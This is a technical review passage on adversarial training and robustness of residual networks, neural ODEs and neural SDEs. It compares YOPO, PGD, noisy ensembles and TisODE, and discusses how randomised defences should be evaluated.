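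The fourth condition requires the first-layer outputs within the adversary's reach to form a convex set, an assumption the theorem doesn't list. Suppose the first layer turns a scalar δ into the pair (δ, δ²), and the loss of a pair (u, v) is v − 2u². The loss is then −δ², so the best attack is δ = 0. At δ = 0, the loss gradient with respect to the pair is (0, 1). The fourth condition would therefore have the adversary maximise δ², but δ = 0 minimises it. A linear first layer avoids this problem. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019) object in *FreeLB* that the analysis assumes a twice-differentiable loss, while the networks in the experiments used ReLU.

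The algorithm itself can do without the theorem, because the chain rule already gives

∂L/∂δ = a_1 · ∂φ_0/∂x,

with the Jacobian taken at x + δ and a_1 the costate just after the first layer. Computing a_1 takes a full pass, but the Jacobian needs only the first layer. The catch is that a_1 also depends on δ, so holding it fixed while δ moves is an approximation.

### The YOPO algorithm

YOPO-m-n trains on a batch as follows.

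1. Choose a starting perturbation δ for each image.
2. Make a full pass on the perturbed images, and keep a_1 and the gradient for the weights.
3. Holding a_1 fixed, take n steps δ ← proj(δ + α · a_1 · ∂φ_0/∂x), recomputing only the first layer each time.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there have been m rounds.
5. Update the weights with the sum of the m weight gradients.

This takes m full passes for m × n attack steps. (The paper's formula computes the weight gradient using the perturbation at the end of each round, which strictly requires one more pass.) PGD-r, the r-step version of PGD training, takes r + 1 full passes for r attack steps. YOPO-5-3 makes 15 attack steps with 5 full passes, while PGD-10 makes 10 with 11. YOPO also trains on the perturbation from every round, while PGD uses only the weight gradient from its last pass.

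Free-m, which appeared at about the same time, replays each batch m times and updates both the weights and the perturbation after every backward pass. Zhang and colleagues describe it as YOPO-m-1 with immediate weight updates. Each perturbation therefore comes from a gradient for slightly older weights, which Zhu and colleagues call the stale gradient problem. YOPO keeps the weights fixed during the search, but its costate becomes outdated.

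### A two-layer example

Suppose a ResNet with a scalar state has f(x) = x² in the first layer and f(x) = −x² in the second, and its output is the loss. Perturbing an input of 0 by δ gives x_1 = δ + δ² and a loss of x_1 − x_1². The costate after the first layer is a_1 = 1 − 2x_1, and the first layer's derivative is 1 + 2δ.

With α = 0.2, the first step of both PGD and YOPO takes δ from 0 to 0.2. At δ = 0.2, the true costate has fallen from 1 to 0.52, so the next PGD step has length 0.2 × 0.52 × 1.4, or about 0.146. YOPO still uses a costate of 1, so its next step has length 0.2 × 1 × 1.4, or 0.28. The table shows where the searches end for two budgets.

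| Search | Full passes in the search | Final δ, loss (ε = 0.3) | Final δ, loss (ε = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-3 | 3 | 0.300, 0.238 | 0.369, 0.250 |
| YOPO-1-3 | 1 | 0.300, 0.238 | 0.500, 0.188 |
| YOPO-2-3 | 2 | 0.300, 0.238 | 0.012, 0.012 |

With the smaller budget, freezing the costate does no harm, because a_1 stays positive over the permitted range from 0 to 0.3 and every search ends at the edge. With the larger budget, the loss peaks near δ = 0.366, and YOPO-1-3 overshoots that point. A second full pass gives a costate of −0.5, which corrects the direction, but three more steps with that value take δ almost back to where it started. In general, the error in the gradient is the change in a_1 since the last full pass times the first layer's Jacobian. This error is small if the later layers respond almost linearly to the changes the perturbation causes.

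### What made YOPO faster?

Zhang and colleagues compared training methods on CIFAR-10 with a Wide ResNet-34 and a budget of 8/255.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD-20 | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-3 | 90.07% | 39.18% | 1,134 |
| PGD-5 | 89.65% | 43.85% | 1,574 |
| PGD-10 | 87.30% | 47.04% | 2,713 |
| Free-8 | 86.29% | 47.00% | 667 |
| YOPO-3-5 | 87.27% | 43.04% | 299 |
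| YOPO-5-3 | 86.70% | 47.98% | 476 |

YOPO-5-3 was 5.7 times as fast as PGD-10 and slightly more robust, but the PGD models trained for 105 epochs (passes through the training set) and the YOPO models for 40. An epoch took about 25.8 minutes with PGD-10 and 11.9 with YOPO-5-3, so the faster search accounts for a factor of 2.2 and the shorter schedule for a factor of 2.6. YOPO may well need fewer epochs, since each weight update uses five perturbations of every image, but the paper gives no result for PGD-10 after 40 epochs.

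A cleaner comparison used TRADES with and without YOPO, training a smaller network, PreAct ResNet-18, for 105 epochs in both cases. YOPO cut the training time from 633 minutes to 259, and accuracy under PGD-20 rose from 44.50% to 46.13%. On MNIST, with a perturbation budget of 0.3, YOPO-5-10 reached 96.27% accuracy under a 40-step attack, close to the 96.56% of PGD-40 training, in about a fifth of the time. PGD-10 training reached only 77.00%, so simply reducing the number of PGD steps did not preserve accuracy.

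It is less clear that searching in the first layer explains YOPO's results. Zhu and colleagues noticed that the "first layer" in the ResNet experiments was a single convolution, which is linear and so has the same Jacobian everywhere. With the costate frozen too, all n inner steps are identical and add up to one step n times as long. YOPO-5-3 with steps of 2/255 is therefore a five-step search with steps of 6/255 that also trains on the intermediate perturbations. Its four-point lead over PGD-5 may come from the longer steps and the extra weight gradients.

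Zhu and colleagues moved the cut to the end of the first transformer block of RoBERTa, a language model, so that the inner steps could make a difference. They compared YOPO with their own method, FreeLB, which also sums the weight gradients from every pass but has no inner steps. FreeLB scored 0.7 to 1.1 points higher than the better YOPO setting on each of three language tasks when the total length of the steps was equal. The inner steps therefore showed no benefit, though the differences are about as large as the spread between training runs, and the tests used ordinary text.

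### Stronger attacks and cheaper training

YOPO kept most of its reported robustness under AutoAttack. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, measured a robust accuracy of 44.83% for the YOPO model, down from the reported 47.98%. The original PGD-trained network's accuracy fell by about as much, from 47.04% to 44.04%, and a Free-trained network's fell from 46.19% to 41.47%. RobustBench lists the same architecture for the YOPO and PGD models, so the comparison between them is close to like-for-like, and it shows YOPO to be as robust as PGD or slightly more so.

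That PGD baseline was not the best available, however. On PreAct ResNet-18, Zhang and colleagues reported 41.61% accuracy under PGD-20 for PGD-10 training and 44.72% for YOPO-5-3. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, reported 50.48% for PGD-10 training on the same kind of network, under a stronger attack with 50 steps and ten restarts. FGSM training from a random starting point, which needs only two full passes per batch, reached 45.60% under that stronger attack. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, had shown that this method could train robust CIFAR-10 classifiers in minutes, partly because it worked with a much shorter training schedule.

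Single-step training uses a stronger version of YOPO's approximation, treating the whole input gradient as constant across the perturbation budget. Training can make this assumption false, causing a failure known as catastrophic overfitting. In one run by Andriushchenko and Flammarion, this happened to plain FGSM training around epoch 23. Accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%, because the network had become so nonlinear near the images that a single gradient no longer led to a damaging perturbation. A random start delays the failure, mainly by making the average perturbation shorter, but accuracy still fell to zero at a budget of 10/255. Andriushchenko and Flammarion prevented the failure with a penalty that keeps the gradients at neighbouring points aligned.

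Later single-step methods are nearly as robust as PGD training. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) retrained more than twenty methods on CIFAR-10 with the same ResNet-18 and schedule and no extra data. PGD training with weight averaging reached 50.49% under AutoAttack in 7,027 seconds. NuAT, which penalises inconsistent predictions around each image, reached 50.10% in 2,937 seconds, and LIET, which removes label information during training, reached 49.99% in 2,605 seconds. Free training took 1,979 seconds but reached only 44.34%. On harder datasets, NuAT did badly, while LIET remained about as robust as PGD training. The comparison did not include YOPO, but a new method would now have to beat these figures, and none of the leading fast methods needs the maximum principle.

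### The game in continuous time

Confining the search to the first layer makes less sense as each layer covers a shorter time step. The first layer of a ResNet with step size h has the Jacobian I + h · ∂f/∂x, which approaches the identity as h shrinks. The inner steps then all follow nearly the same direction, as they do when the first layer is linear. To keep its advantage, YOPO would have to freeze the costate at a fixed time, such as a tenth of the way through, and run all the layers before that point in each inner step.

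In continuous time, a first-order approximation can replace the search altogether. Wöhrer, in *Robust neural ODEs*, writes the worst-case loss for a small L-infinity budget as approximately

L + ε ‖a(0)‖₁,

where ‖a(0)‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the costate's entries at the input. Training can minimise this expression directly, though differentiating the second term requires a further set of adjoint equations. In the two-layer example, the formula predicts a loss of 0.3 for ε = 0.3, against a true maximum of 0.238, and 0.5 for ε = 0.5, against 0.25. On MNIST with a budget of 0.2, this kind of training raised accuracy from 8.2% to 91.98%, but only under a single-step attack, which is the attack that the approximation assumes.

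In *A minimax optimal control approach for robust neural ODEs*, Cipriani, Scagliotti and Wöhrer (2023) kept the maximum and addressed a different difficulty, that several attacks can be equally bad. For example, suppose a single layer is x_1 = θ − δ, with loss x_1² and |δ| ≤ 1. The worst-case loss is (|θ| + 1)², so the best weight is θ = 0, where δ = 1 and δ = −1 do the same damage. But if the adversary were certain to choose δ = 1, the best weight would be θ = 1. The third condition of the theorem by Zhang and colleagues holds only if the weights and the attack are each the best reply to the other, so it fails at the true optimum.

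Cipriani and colleagues give every training point a finite list of perturbations and prove a maximum principle with a coefficient for each perturbation. The coefficients for a training point are nonnegative and add up to 1, and only perturbations that attain the maximum loss can have a positive coefficient. The optimal network weights satisfy the maximum principle for the average of the losses weighted by these coefficients. In the example, coefficients of ½ and ½ make the two gradients, −2 and 2, cancel at θ = 0.

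The algorithm recalculates the coefficients during training, in proportion to exp(c · loss), because the theorem doesn't give them in advance. With c = 0 every perturbation counts equally, and as c grows the weight concentrates on the one with the highest loss. With c = 100, two perturbations with losses of 1.00 and 0.98 get coefficients of 0.88 and 0.12. In each iteration, the algorithm runs all the perturbed points forward and their costates backward, then chooses new weights at every layer to increase the Hamiltonian without moving too far from the old ones.

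The experiment used a 20-layer ResNet and 200 points in a square, divided into two classes by a curved boundary. Each point had four perturbations of length 0.02. In the table, a "confident mistake" is one the network made with more than 70% confidence.

| Training | Test accuracy | Confident mistakes, as a share of all mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Unperturbed points | 94.12% | 78.50% |
| All perturbations equally | 94.26% | 72.57% |
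| Weighted, c = 100 | 94.12% | 65.13% |
| Worst perturbation only | 94.68% | 55.76% |

Training on the worst perturbation alone gave the best result in both columns and the lowest worst-case loss. But the loss oscillated, because improving the model's performance on one perturbation often made another the worst. Weighting made training smoother but the model somewhat less robust. Finding the worst of four perturbations in two dimensions is trivial. In an image with thousands of pixel values, a short list of perturbations would miss most of the dangerous directions, and Cipriani and colleagues leave that case to future work.

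### An adversary at every layer

If the adversary may also add r_k to the state at layer k, so that x_{k+1} = φ_k(x_k + r_k, θ_k), the fourth condition applies at every layer. Each r_k must then minimise H_k(x_k + r_k, p_{k+1}, θ_k) within its own budget, so the adversary's minimisations now involve the weights of every layer.

One full pass still gives all the costates, and with these fixed, each r_k can be updated using only its own layer. But a round of these updates runs every layer once, which takes about as much computation as a full pass unless the layers run in parallel. The hidden states also become outdated, because changing r_0 changes x_1 and therefore the point at which r_1 acts. YOPO avoids this problem when the adversary changes only the input, because the clean input is known exactly.

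In continuous time, the adversary adds a term u(t) to the dynamics. If its objective includes a quadratic penalty on u, the best choice is the term from *Layer-wise Adversarial Defense*, u = η a(t)ᵀ. If the perturbation instead has a fixed limit ‖u(t)‖ ≤ ρ at each moment, the maximum principle gives u = ρ a(t)ᵀ/‖a(t)‖. This term has the same length at every depth, so the most sensitive layers no longer get the largest perturbations.

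An adversary can also act throughout the network by disturbing its weights. In *Control Disturbance Rejection in Neural ODEs*, Bayram, Belabbas and Başar (2025) let the adversary change every weight at every time by up to ρ. They estimated the effect on the output with the variation-of-constants formula and subtracted a penalty on the size of the disturbance. For a network with one output, the worst disturbance under this estimate is proportional at each time to the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. As in Zach's lifted networks, this disturbance is zero once the network fits a training point exactly.

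Bayram and colleagues tested the method on a 100-layer ResNet that classified points as inside or outside a disk. When trained with ρ = 0.1, the network stayed near 96% accuracy for weight disturbances of up to 0.1, and its accuracy then declined steadily. An ordinarily trained network was more accurate for disturbances of up to about 0.07, but its accuracy fell quickly beyond that. The experiment did not test attacks on the input. An input attack acts on the first layer like a change to its bias, since W(x + δ) + b = Wx + (b + Wδ), but it does not change the weights of later layers. Much of this training therefore prepares the network for disturbances that an input attacker cannot cause.

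## What if the perturbation at each layer is random?

The hidden perturbations discussed so far mostly followed the loss gradient. Gaussian noise takes less computation because it needs no gradient, and several groups have added it to the layers of ResNets and neural ODEs, both in training and at test time. Noise is a very weak attack because, in a space of 3,072 dimensions, typically only about 1/55 of its length lies along the gradient. The argument for using it is that averaging over the noise gives a smoother classifier.

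### Why noise scales with the square root of h

Suppose each of N layers adds independent noise of standard deviation s to every coordinate and otherwise passes the state on unchanged. The variances add up to Ns², so the final standard deviation is s√N. With 100 layers and s = σ, this is 10σ. To keep the total at σ over one unit of time, each layer should add noise of standard deviation σ/√N, which is σ√h for a step size of h = 1/N. Scaling the noise by h, as suits gradient-based perturbations, would make it too small.

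| Noise added at each layer | Total for N = 100 | Total for N = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| σ | 10σ | 100σ |
| σ√h | σ | σ |
| σh | 0.1σ | 0.01σ |

A noisy residual layer is then

x_{k+1} = x_k + h f(x_k, θ_k) + σ√h z_k,

where z_k is a fresh standard Gaussian vector. As h goes to zero, this becomes a stochastic differential equation (SDE):

dx = f(x, t, θ) dt + σ dB.

Here B is Brownian motion, a random path whose change over any interval of length h is Gaussian with variance h and independent of what came before. Tzen and Raginsky took this limit for generative models in *Neural Stochastic Differential Equations* (2019). The layers also stretch or shrink the noise that earlier layers added. Over one unit of time, the accumulated noise has standard deviation 0.66σ under f(x) = −x and 1.79σ under f(x) = x.

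Dropout, which sets random activations to zero during training, is another source of noise. Sun, Tao and Du (2018), in *Stochastic Training of Residual Networks*, applied it to the correction f in each block, keeping each entry with probability p and dividing the kept entries by p. They found that the matching SDE has a noise term of size √(h(1 − p)/p) times f. With p = 0.9, that factor is 0.33 for h = 1 but only 0.033 for h = 0.01, so the noise from dropout at a fixed rate disappears in the continuous limit.

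### A classifier as the solution of a diffusion equation

Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2019), in *ResNets Ensemble via the Feynman-Kac Formalism to Improve Natural and Robust Accuracies*, used noise to smooth the whole classifier. Let u(x, t) be the class probabilities that the network would output if its hidden state at time t were x. Following a trajectory doesn't change where it ends, so u is constant along it:

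∂u/∂t + f · ∇u = 0.

This is a transport equation. At t = 1, u is the final classification layer, and at t = 0 it is the whole network as a function of its input. Wang and colleagues attribute adversarial examples to irregularity in u(x, 0), since a complicated f can make the output change sharply over tiny distances. Their remedy is a diffusion term, like the one that spreads heat:

∂u/∂t + f · ∇u + ½σ²Δu = 0,

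where Δu is the sum of the second derivatives of u.

Nobody can solve this equation on a grid with thousands of dimensions, but the Feynman-Kac formula gives the solution at a single input as an average:

u(x̂, 0) = E[u(x(1), 1)], where x(0) = x̂ and dx = f dt + σ dB.

To see why in one dimension, let the state move by hf + σ√h z and expand u to second order. The average change in u is h(∂u/∂t + f ∂u/∂x + ½σ² ∂²u/∂x²), plus smaller terms. The noise scales with √h, so it contributes at the same order as f. The diffusion equation sets the bracket to zero, so the average of u stays constant along noisy paths. The value of u at the input is therefore the average output of many noisy runs.

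For example, let f = 0 and suppose the last layer assigns class B to x ≤ 0 and to the narrow interval from 0.29 to 0.31, and class A to everything else. With σ = 0.1, a run that starts at 0.30 ends in that interval only about 8% of the time, so the averaged classifier gives A a probability of 92%. Diffusion has removed the interval of class B but has hardly moved the main boundary from 0. An input at 0.02 is about as easy to push across that boundary as before, although the probabilities now change more gradually.

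Wang and colleagues also cite a theorem that an input change δ alters the output by at most C(‖δ‖/σ)^α. The values of C and α are not given, so the theorem can't be used to certify a particular image. In an earlier version of the paper, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2018) bound the gradient of u, and the noise multiplies that bound by e^{−σ²}. At σ = 0.1 this factor is 0.99, so the noise lowers the bound by about 1%.

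### Training and testing the noisy ensemble

The practical method averages n noisy ResNets and trains them together. For each batch, it takes these steps.

1. Add a random start to each image, then run ten attack steps of 2/255 against the ensemble, within a budget of 8/255.
2. Run the attacked images through all n networks, adding Gaussian noise after every residual block, and average the outputs.
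3. Backpropagate the loss and update the weights of all n networks.

The noise stays on at test time, and the prediction is again the average. The noise is proportional to the spread of the layer's activations, with no factor of √h, and the main experiments set σ to 0.1 at every depth. If the residual blocks passed the noise forward unchanged, it would accumulate to 0.73 over the 54 blocks of ResNet110 and 0.30 over the nine blocks of ResNet20, so the two networks don't approximate the same SDE.

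The table gives results after adversarial training. The 20-step attack and the CW attack both averaged gradients over five runs.

| Dataset | Model | Clean | 20-step attack | CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet20 | 75.11% | 46.03% | 58.73% |
| CIFAR-10 | One noisy ResNet20 | 77.21% | 49.06% | 65.69% |
| CIFAR-10 | Five noisy ResNet20s | 82.52% | 51.48% | 67.73% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet110 | 82.19% | 52.02% | 62.92% |
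| CIFAR-10 | Two noisy ResNet110s | 82.43% | 53.03% | 68.67% |
| CIFAR-10 | One noisy Wide ResNet-34 | 86.19% | 56.60% | 69.32% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet20 | 46.02% | 23.23% | 32.42% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet44 | 50.38% | 25.81% | 36.06% |
| CIFAR-100 | Five noisy ResNet20s | 51.72% | 27.80% | 40.44% |

Combining the last two noisy CIFAR-10 models raised accuracy under the 20-step attack to 57.94%, compared with 56.61% for TRADES, the leading method at the time.

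The Feynman-Kac formula averages many runs of a single network, whereas these ensembles contain networks with different weights. Wang and colleagues also averaged five runs of one noisy ResNet20, as in the formula, and got 49.20% accuracy under attack, only 0.14 points more than a single run. Of the 5.45 points gained with five networks, about 3.0 came from adding noise to one network, 0.1 from averaging its runs and 2.3 from giving the five networks separate weights. Noise also helps in an ensemble, since two jointly trained ResNet20s reached 47.28% without it and 50.06% with it.

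Raising the noise level σ from 0.05 to 0.4 made little difference either. Robust accuracy for two ResNet20s stayed between 50.0% and 50.5%, then fell to 43.5% at σ = 0.8. The noise is at most a supplement to adversarial training, because one noisy ResNet20 trained without adversarial examples had an accuracy of 27.93% under FGSM and 0% under the 20-step attack.

### Neural SDE and its stability condition

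*Neural SDE* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2019; a different group from the one that wrote *Adversarial Noise Propagation*) added noise to a neural ODE instead. The model has a convolutional block, then an SDE, then a linear classifier. The paper compared additive noise, σ dB, with multiplicative noise, σx dB, which grows with the state, and with a dropout-like noise proportional to f.

Their stability analysis follows two runs that start a small distance ξ apart and receive the same noise. Additive noise shifts both runs equally and cancels from the difference, so it doesn't directly affect how ξ grows. Multiplicative noise leaves a term σξ dB. If f has Lipschitz constant L and one Brownian motion multiplies all the coordinates, the long-run growth rate of ξ is at most L − σ²/2 with probability one. Displacements then die out if

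σ² > 2L.

Noise with an average of zero can shrink the displacement ξ. In one dimension with f(x) = Lx, each short step multiplies ξ by 1 + Lh + σ√h z. The logarithm of this factor averages about (L − σ²/2)h. The noise lowers this average because equal percentage falls and rises leave a net loss; for example, a 10% fall followed by a 10% rise leaves a loss of 1%. With L = 1 and σ = 2, the median displacement after one unit of time is 0.37 times its initial size, but the mean is 2.72 times the initial size. The displacement has grown in 31% of runs, which is possible because the condition concerns only what happens eventually, and a network stops at a fixed time.

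A more serious problem in this example is that the noise multiplies the clean and perturbed states by the same random factor, so a displacement that starts at 10% of the state remains at 10%. Shrinking every state by the same factor doesn't make two classes easier to tell apart. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that very strong noise would also remove useful features. For L = 5, the condition requires σ above 3.2, so the noise over one unit of time would be several times larger than the state.

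Additive noise can still help through the averaging in the Feynman-Kac formula. In the sliver example, it doesn't change the distance between two runs, but it smooths the output averaged over the noise.

On clean CIFAR-10 images, the neural ODE reached 81.63% accuracy. Adding noise in both training and testing raised this to 83.89% with additive noise, 83.76% with multiplicative noise and 84.55% with dropout noise. On the most heavily corrupted images, with damage such as blur and fog, dropout noise raised accuracy from 53.02% to 55.99%. In Liu and colleagues' plots of accuracy under PGD, dropout noise is highest, multiplicative noise next and the plain neural ODE lowest. The paper does not describe averaging the attack's gradients over the noise, so the plots may overstate the benefit of noise.

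In an independent study, *Stochasticity in Neural ODEs*, Oganesyan, Volokhova and Vetrov (2020) compared a neural ODE with an additive-noise SDE on CIFAR-10. The SDE was more accurate on clean images only when the models were trained without data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images). Without augmentation, the SDE scored 86.7% with its noise switched off at test time, and the ODE scored 85.0%. With augmentation, both scored 90.9%. They did not test adversarial attacks.

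### How randomness misleads an attack

When a network draws new noise on every run, the attacker computes a gradient for one version of it and the defender classifies the image with another. Däubener and Fischer (2022), in *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks*, worked out the consequence for a linear classifier. Let m be the lead of the right class over a wrong one, g the gradient of that lead during classification, and α the angle between −g and the attack. If α is less than 90°, the attack must have a length of at least

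m/(‖g‖ cos α).

For a deterministic network, the attacker can make cos α equal to 1. Noise increases α, so the attack has to be longer.

Suppose the average gradient has length 1 in 3,072 dimensions, and the layer noise adds an error of standard deviation 0.05 to each entry. The error's total length is then about 2.8, so a gradient from one run is mostly error. Its cosine with the average gradient is 0.34, so an L2 attack of length 0.5 moves the input only 0.17 along the average gradient. Averaging 20 gradients raises the cosine to 0.85 and the movement to 0.42. The single-gradient attack therefore makes the same network look much more robust.

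This averaging is called Expectation over Transformation (EOT). *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) explains that it works because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients. If the defender averages the outputs of several runs, the attack should raise the loss of the averaged output rather than the average of the separate losses, since the two differ for cross-entropy.

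Each gradient also has to be accurate. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) found that approximate gradients had made a defence based on random image changes look stronger than it was. For neural SDEs, Tzen and Raginsky warn that the backward costate method can't simply run through a black-box SDE solver as it can for an ODE. It is safer to backpropagate through the solver's own steps, using the same noise as in the forward pass.

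In *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, Croce and Hein applied a stronger test to Wang and colleagues' five-network model. They averaged 20 gradients at each step of AutoAttack's PGD variants and changed Square Attack to accept a move only if it helped on average over 20 runs. They left out FAB because it stops so close to the decision boundary that new noise can undo the attack. The model's robust accuracy averaged 45.56% over five evaluations, down from the reported 51.48%. The other eight entries in their table of randomised defences fell further, by 8 to 38 percentage points.

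Some of the noisy ensemble's robustness is therefore real, but its advantage over an ordinary network is uncertain because Croce and Hein did not test the plain ResNet20. The PGD-trained and YOPO networks in the previous section each lost about three points under AutoAttack. If the plain ResNet20 lost a similar amount, it would score 43%, and the ensemble, which is five times the size, would score about 2.5 points higher.

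### What a fair test requires

In a fair test, the attacker knows the noise distribution, and the evaluator increases the number of gradients averaged at each step until accuracy stops falling. The evaluator classifies the attacked images with fresh noise and compares the model with a noise-free one of the same size under an equally strong attack. This takes a lot of computation. An attack with 100 steps and 20 gradients per step needs 2,000 forward and backward passes per image.

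Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, propose a check that needs less computation: fix the random seed so that every run uses the same noise. If the defence works by smoothing, most of its robustness should survive. It did for two of the three defences they tested. The third, DiffPure, which adds noise to an image and then removes it with a diffusion model, fell from 88% to 67% under a PGD attack. Alternating among three noise patterns restored the full 88%. Lucas and colleagues emphasise that most of the robustness survived, but the 21 points lost with a fixed seed could well have come from changing noise that confused the attack. Fixing the seed keeps the noise in place, whereas switching it off can damage the model. In the study by Oganesyan and colleagues, an SDE trained with augmentation on TinyImageNet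 scored 37.4% without its noise, compared with 50.1% for the neural ODE.

Randomness also gives an attacker repeated chances with the same image. If a network classifies an attacked image correctly with probability p on each run, it gets all N attempts right with probability p^N. At p = 0.95, it gets 20 attempts right only 36% of the time. Average accuracy measures robustness to a single attempt, so it overstates robustness when the attacker can try many times and needs only one success.

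*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) studies a network with random initial states and uses the randomised version of AutoAttack, with EOT, as its main test. It presents RobustBench scores only as context because they come from the standard version. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) multiplies the features after each block by random numbers between 0 and 1. Unlike the multiplicative noise in Neural SDE, this can never enlarge a displacement when both runs use the same random numbers. However, it can also shrink the differences between classes.

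The direction of the noise may matter more than its presence. *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (2026) measured how hidden activations differ between clean and modified images, then injected noise with the same covariance. This structured noise gave more robustness than unstructured noise against many attacks, though the benefit depended on the noise's strength and the layer. Covariances derived from adversarial images also transferred well to other perturbations. The paper injected noise into a single layer and left the case an SDE describes, with noise at several layers, to future work.

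## Are continuous-depth networks robust without adversarial training?

In tests by Wang and colleagues, noise alone could not replace adversarial training. Other researchers have claimed that neural ODEs resist attacks without noise or adversarial examples, simply because their depth is continuous. If that were true, neural ODEs would save most of the computation of adversarial training and avoid its loss of clean accuracy.

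### The first comparison

*On Robustness of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (Yan, Du and colleagues, 2019) compared pairs of image classifiers that differed only in the middle, where one had a neural ODE and the other had ordinary residual blocks. The paper calls the second model a CNN (convolutional neural network). Both models began with the same convolutional layers and ended with the same kind of linear classifier. They had nearly equal numbers of parameters, about 140,000 each for MNIST and for SVHN (a set of photographed house numbers) and about 280,000 each for ImgNet10 (a ten-class subset of ImageNet).

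Yan and colleagues solved the ODE from time 0 to time 1 in ten equal Euler steps and computed the gradients by backpropagating through those steps. They trained every model three times with a weight decay (a penalty on large weights) of 0.0005. They tested only on images that the model classified correctly before the perturbation. The table shows some of their results. "With noise" means that the training set also contained copies of the images with added Gaussian noise.

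| Dataset | Training | Perturbation | CNN | Neural ODE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Clean | FGSM, 0.3 | 24.0% | 42.1% |
| SVHN | Clean | Gaussian noise | 60.9% | 78.2% |
| SVHN | Clean | FGSM, 8/255 | 5.4% | 30.9% |
| ImgNet10 | Clean | FGSM, 8/255 | 18.1% | 27.2% |
| MNIST | With noise | PGD, 0.3 | 0.0% | 13.0% |
| SVHN | With noise | PGD, 5/255 | 14.0% | 27.2% |
| ImgNet10 | With noise | PGD, 5/255 | 11.2% | 12.3% |

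The 25.5-point gap on SVHN under FGSM is far larger than the variation between runs (standard deviation about 1.5 points). The 1.1-point gap on ImgNet10 under PGD could easily be chance, since the standard deviations were 1.2 points for the CNN and 0.6 for the neural ODE.

The two models have equal parameter counts, but the neural ODE uses more computation because it evaluates f ten times where a residual block evaluates it once. In an appendix, Yan and colleagues gave both models 20 evaluations on MNIST. The ODE took Euler steps of 0.05, and the CNN applied one residual block 20 times with the same weights. Under FGSM at 0.15, the neural ODE's lead fell from 20.1 points in the main experiment to 5.6 (87.5% against 81.9%). At 0.3, it fell from 18.1 points to 3.7. Under PGD at 0.2, the neural ODE scored 11.8% and the CNN 4.8%.

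Most of the advantage on MNIST therefore seems to come from applying the same weights many times, which a ResNet can also do. The two models in this control use almost the same formula at each step: the CNN computes x + f(x), and the neural ODE computes x + 0.05 f(x, t). Both are Euler solutions, but the CNN covers a total time of 20 and the neural ODE a total time of 1. The remaining gap may reflect the shorter total time rather than continuity.

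### Trajectories that never cross can still separate

Yan and colleagues attribute the advantage to the uniqueness of solutions, which keeps trajectories from meeting. If the state is a single number, a trajectory that starts between two others stays between them. Suppose z₂(0) < z₁(0) < z₃(0). If a perturbation moves z₁(0) by less than its distance to either neighbour, the perturbed trajectory also stays between the neighbours, so the output changes by at most z₃(T) − z₂(T). They argue that a CNN has no such bound.

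The bound is correct in one dimension, but it can be very loose because neighbouring trajectories can move apart. Under dx/dt = 5x, trajectories that start at −0.01 and 0.01 never cross, but at time 1 they are at −1.48 and 1.48.

In two dimensions, the argument fails altogether, because a trajectory can leave the space between its neighbours without crossing either of them. Take the dynamics

dx/dt = 0, dy/dt = cos(50πx).

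Three points start at y = 0, with x equal to −0.01, 0 and 0.01. At time 1, the outer two haven't moved, since cos(π/2) = 0, and are still 0.02 apart, but the middle point has moved to (0, 1). A point that starts at x = 0.005 finishes at y = 0.71. Changing the middle point's input by 0.005 therefore changes its output by 0.29, about 15 times the distance between the outer points. Enclosing a state in the plane takes a closed curve of neighbours, and enclosing one in a feature map with thousands of dimensions takes a surface with thousands of dimensions. The flow can stretch that surface as far as its Jacobians allow.

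The argument doesn't distinguish neural ODEs from ResNets either. An Euler step keeps scalar states in order, and keeps distinct states distinct in any dimension, if h times the Lipschitz constant of f is below 1. As hongsuh7 (2020) points out in the blog post *neural ode robustness*, this property requires only a moderately small step, not a continuous limit. Grönwall's bound also applies to ResNets. Yet in a 2025 literature review, De Marinis and colleagues still describe neural ODEs as intrinsically more robust, arguing that residual networks lack a bound on how far the output can move.

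### The TisODE regulariser

Yan and colleagues tried to keep neighbouring trajectories together with a method called TisODE, short for time-invariant steady neural ODE. It makes two changes. The first is to remove the time input from f, so that the equation becomes dz/dt = f(z). A run that starts from a state the original trajectory reaches at time T′ then follows the same curve, T′ ahead. Its output is z(T + T′) instead of z(T), and for T′ up to T the difference is at most

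‖ ∫_T^{2T} |f(z(t))| dt ‖,

with the absolute value taken entry by entry. The second change is to add this quantity to the training loss for every image, with a weight of 0.1. During training, the solver has to continue to time 2T to compute it. If the penalty is small, the state has almost stopped moving by time T.

This derivation covers only perturbations that move the state along its own trajectory, which is one direction out of thousands. Suppose all the training states lie on the line y = 0 and the dynamics are dx/dt = 0 and dy/dt = y. States on that line don't move, so the penalty is zero, but a displacement in y grows by a factor of e in one unit of time. *Stable Neural ODE with Lyapunov-Stable Equilibrium Points for Defending Against Adversarial Attacks* (Kang, Ding and colleagues, 2021) gives a simpler counterexample, f = 0. The trajectories never cross and the penalty is zero,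 but the network passes every perturbation on unchanged.

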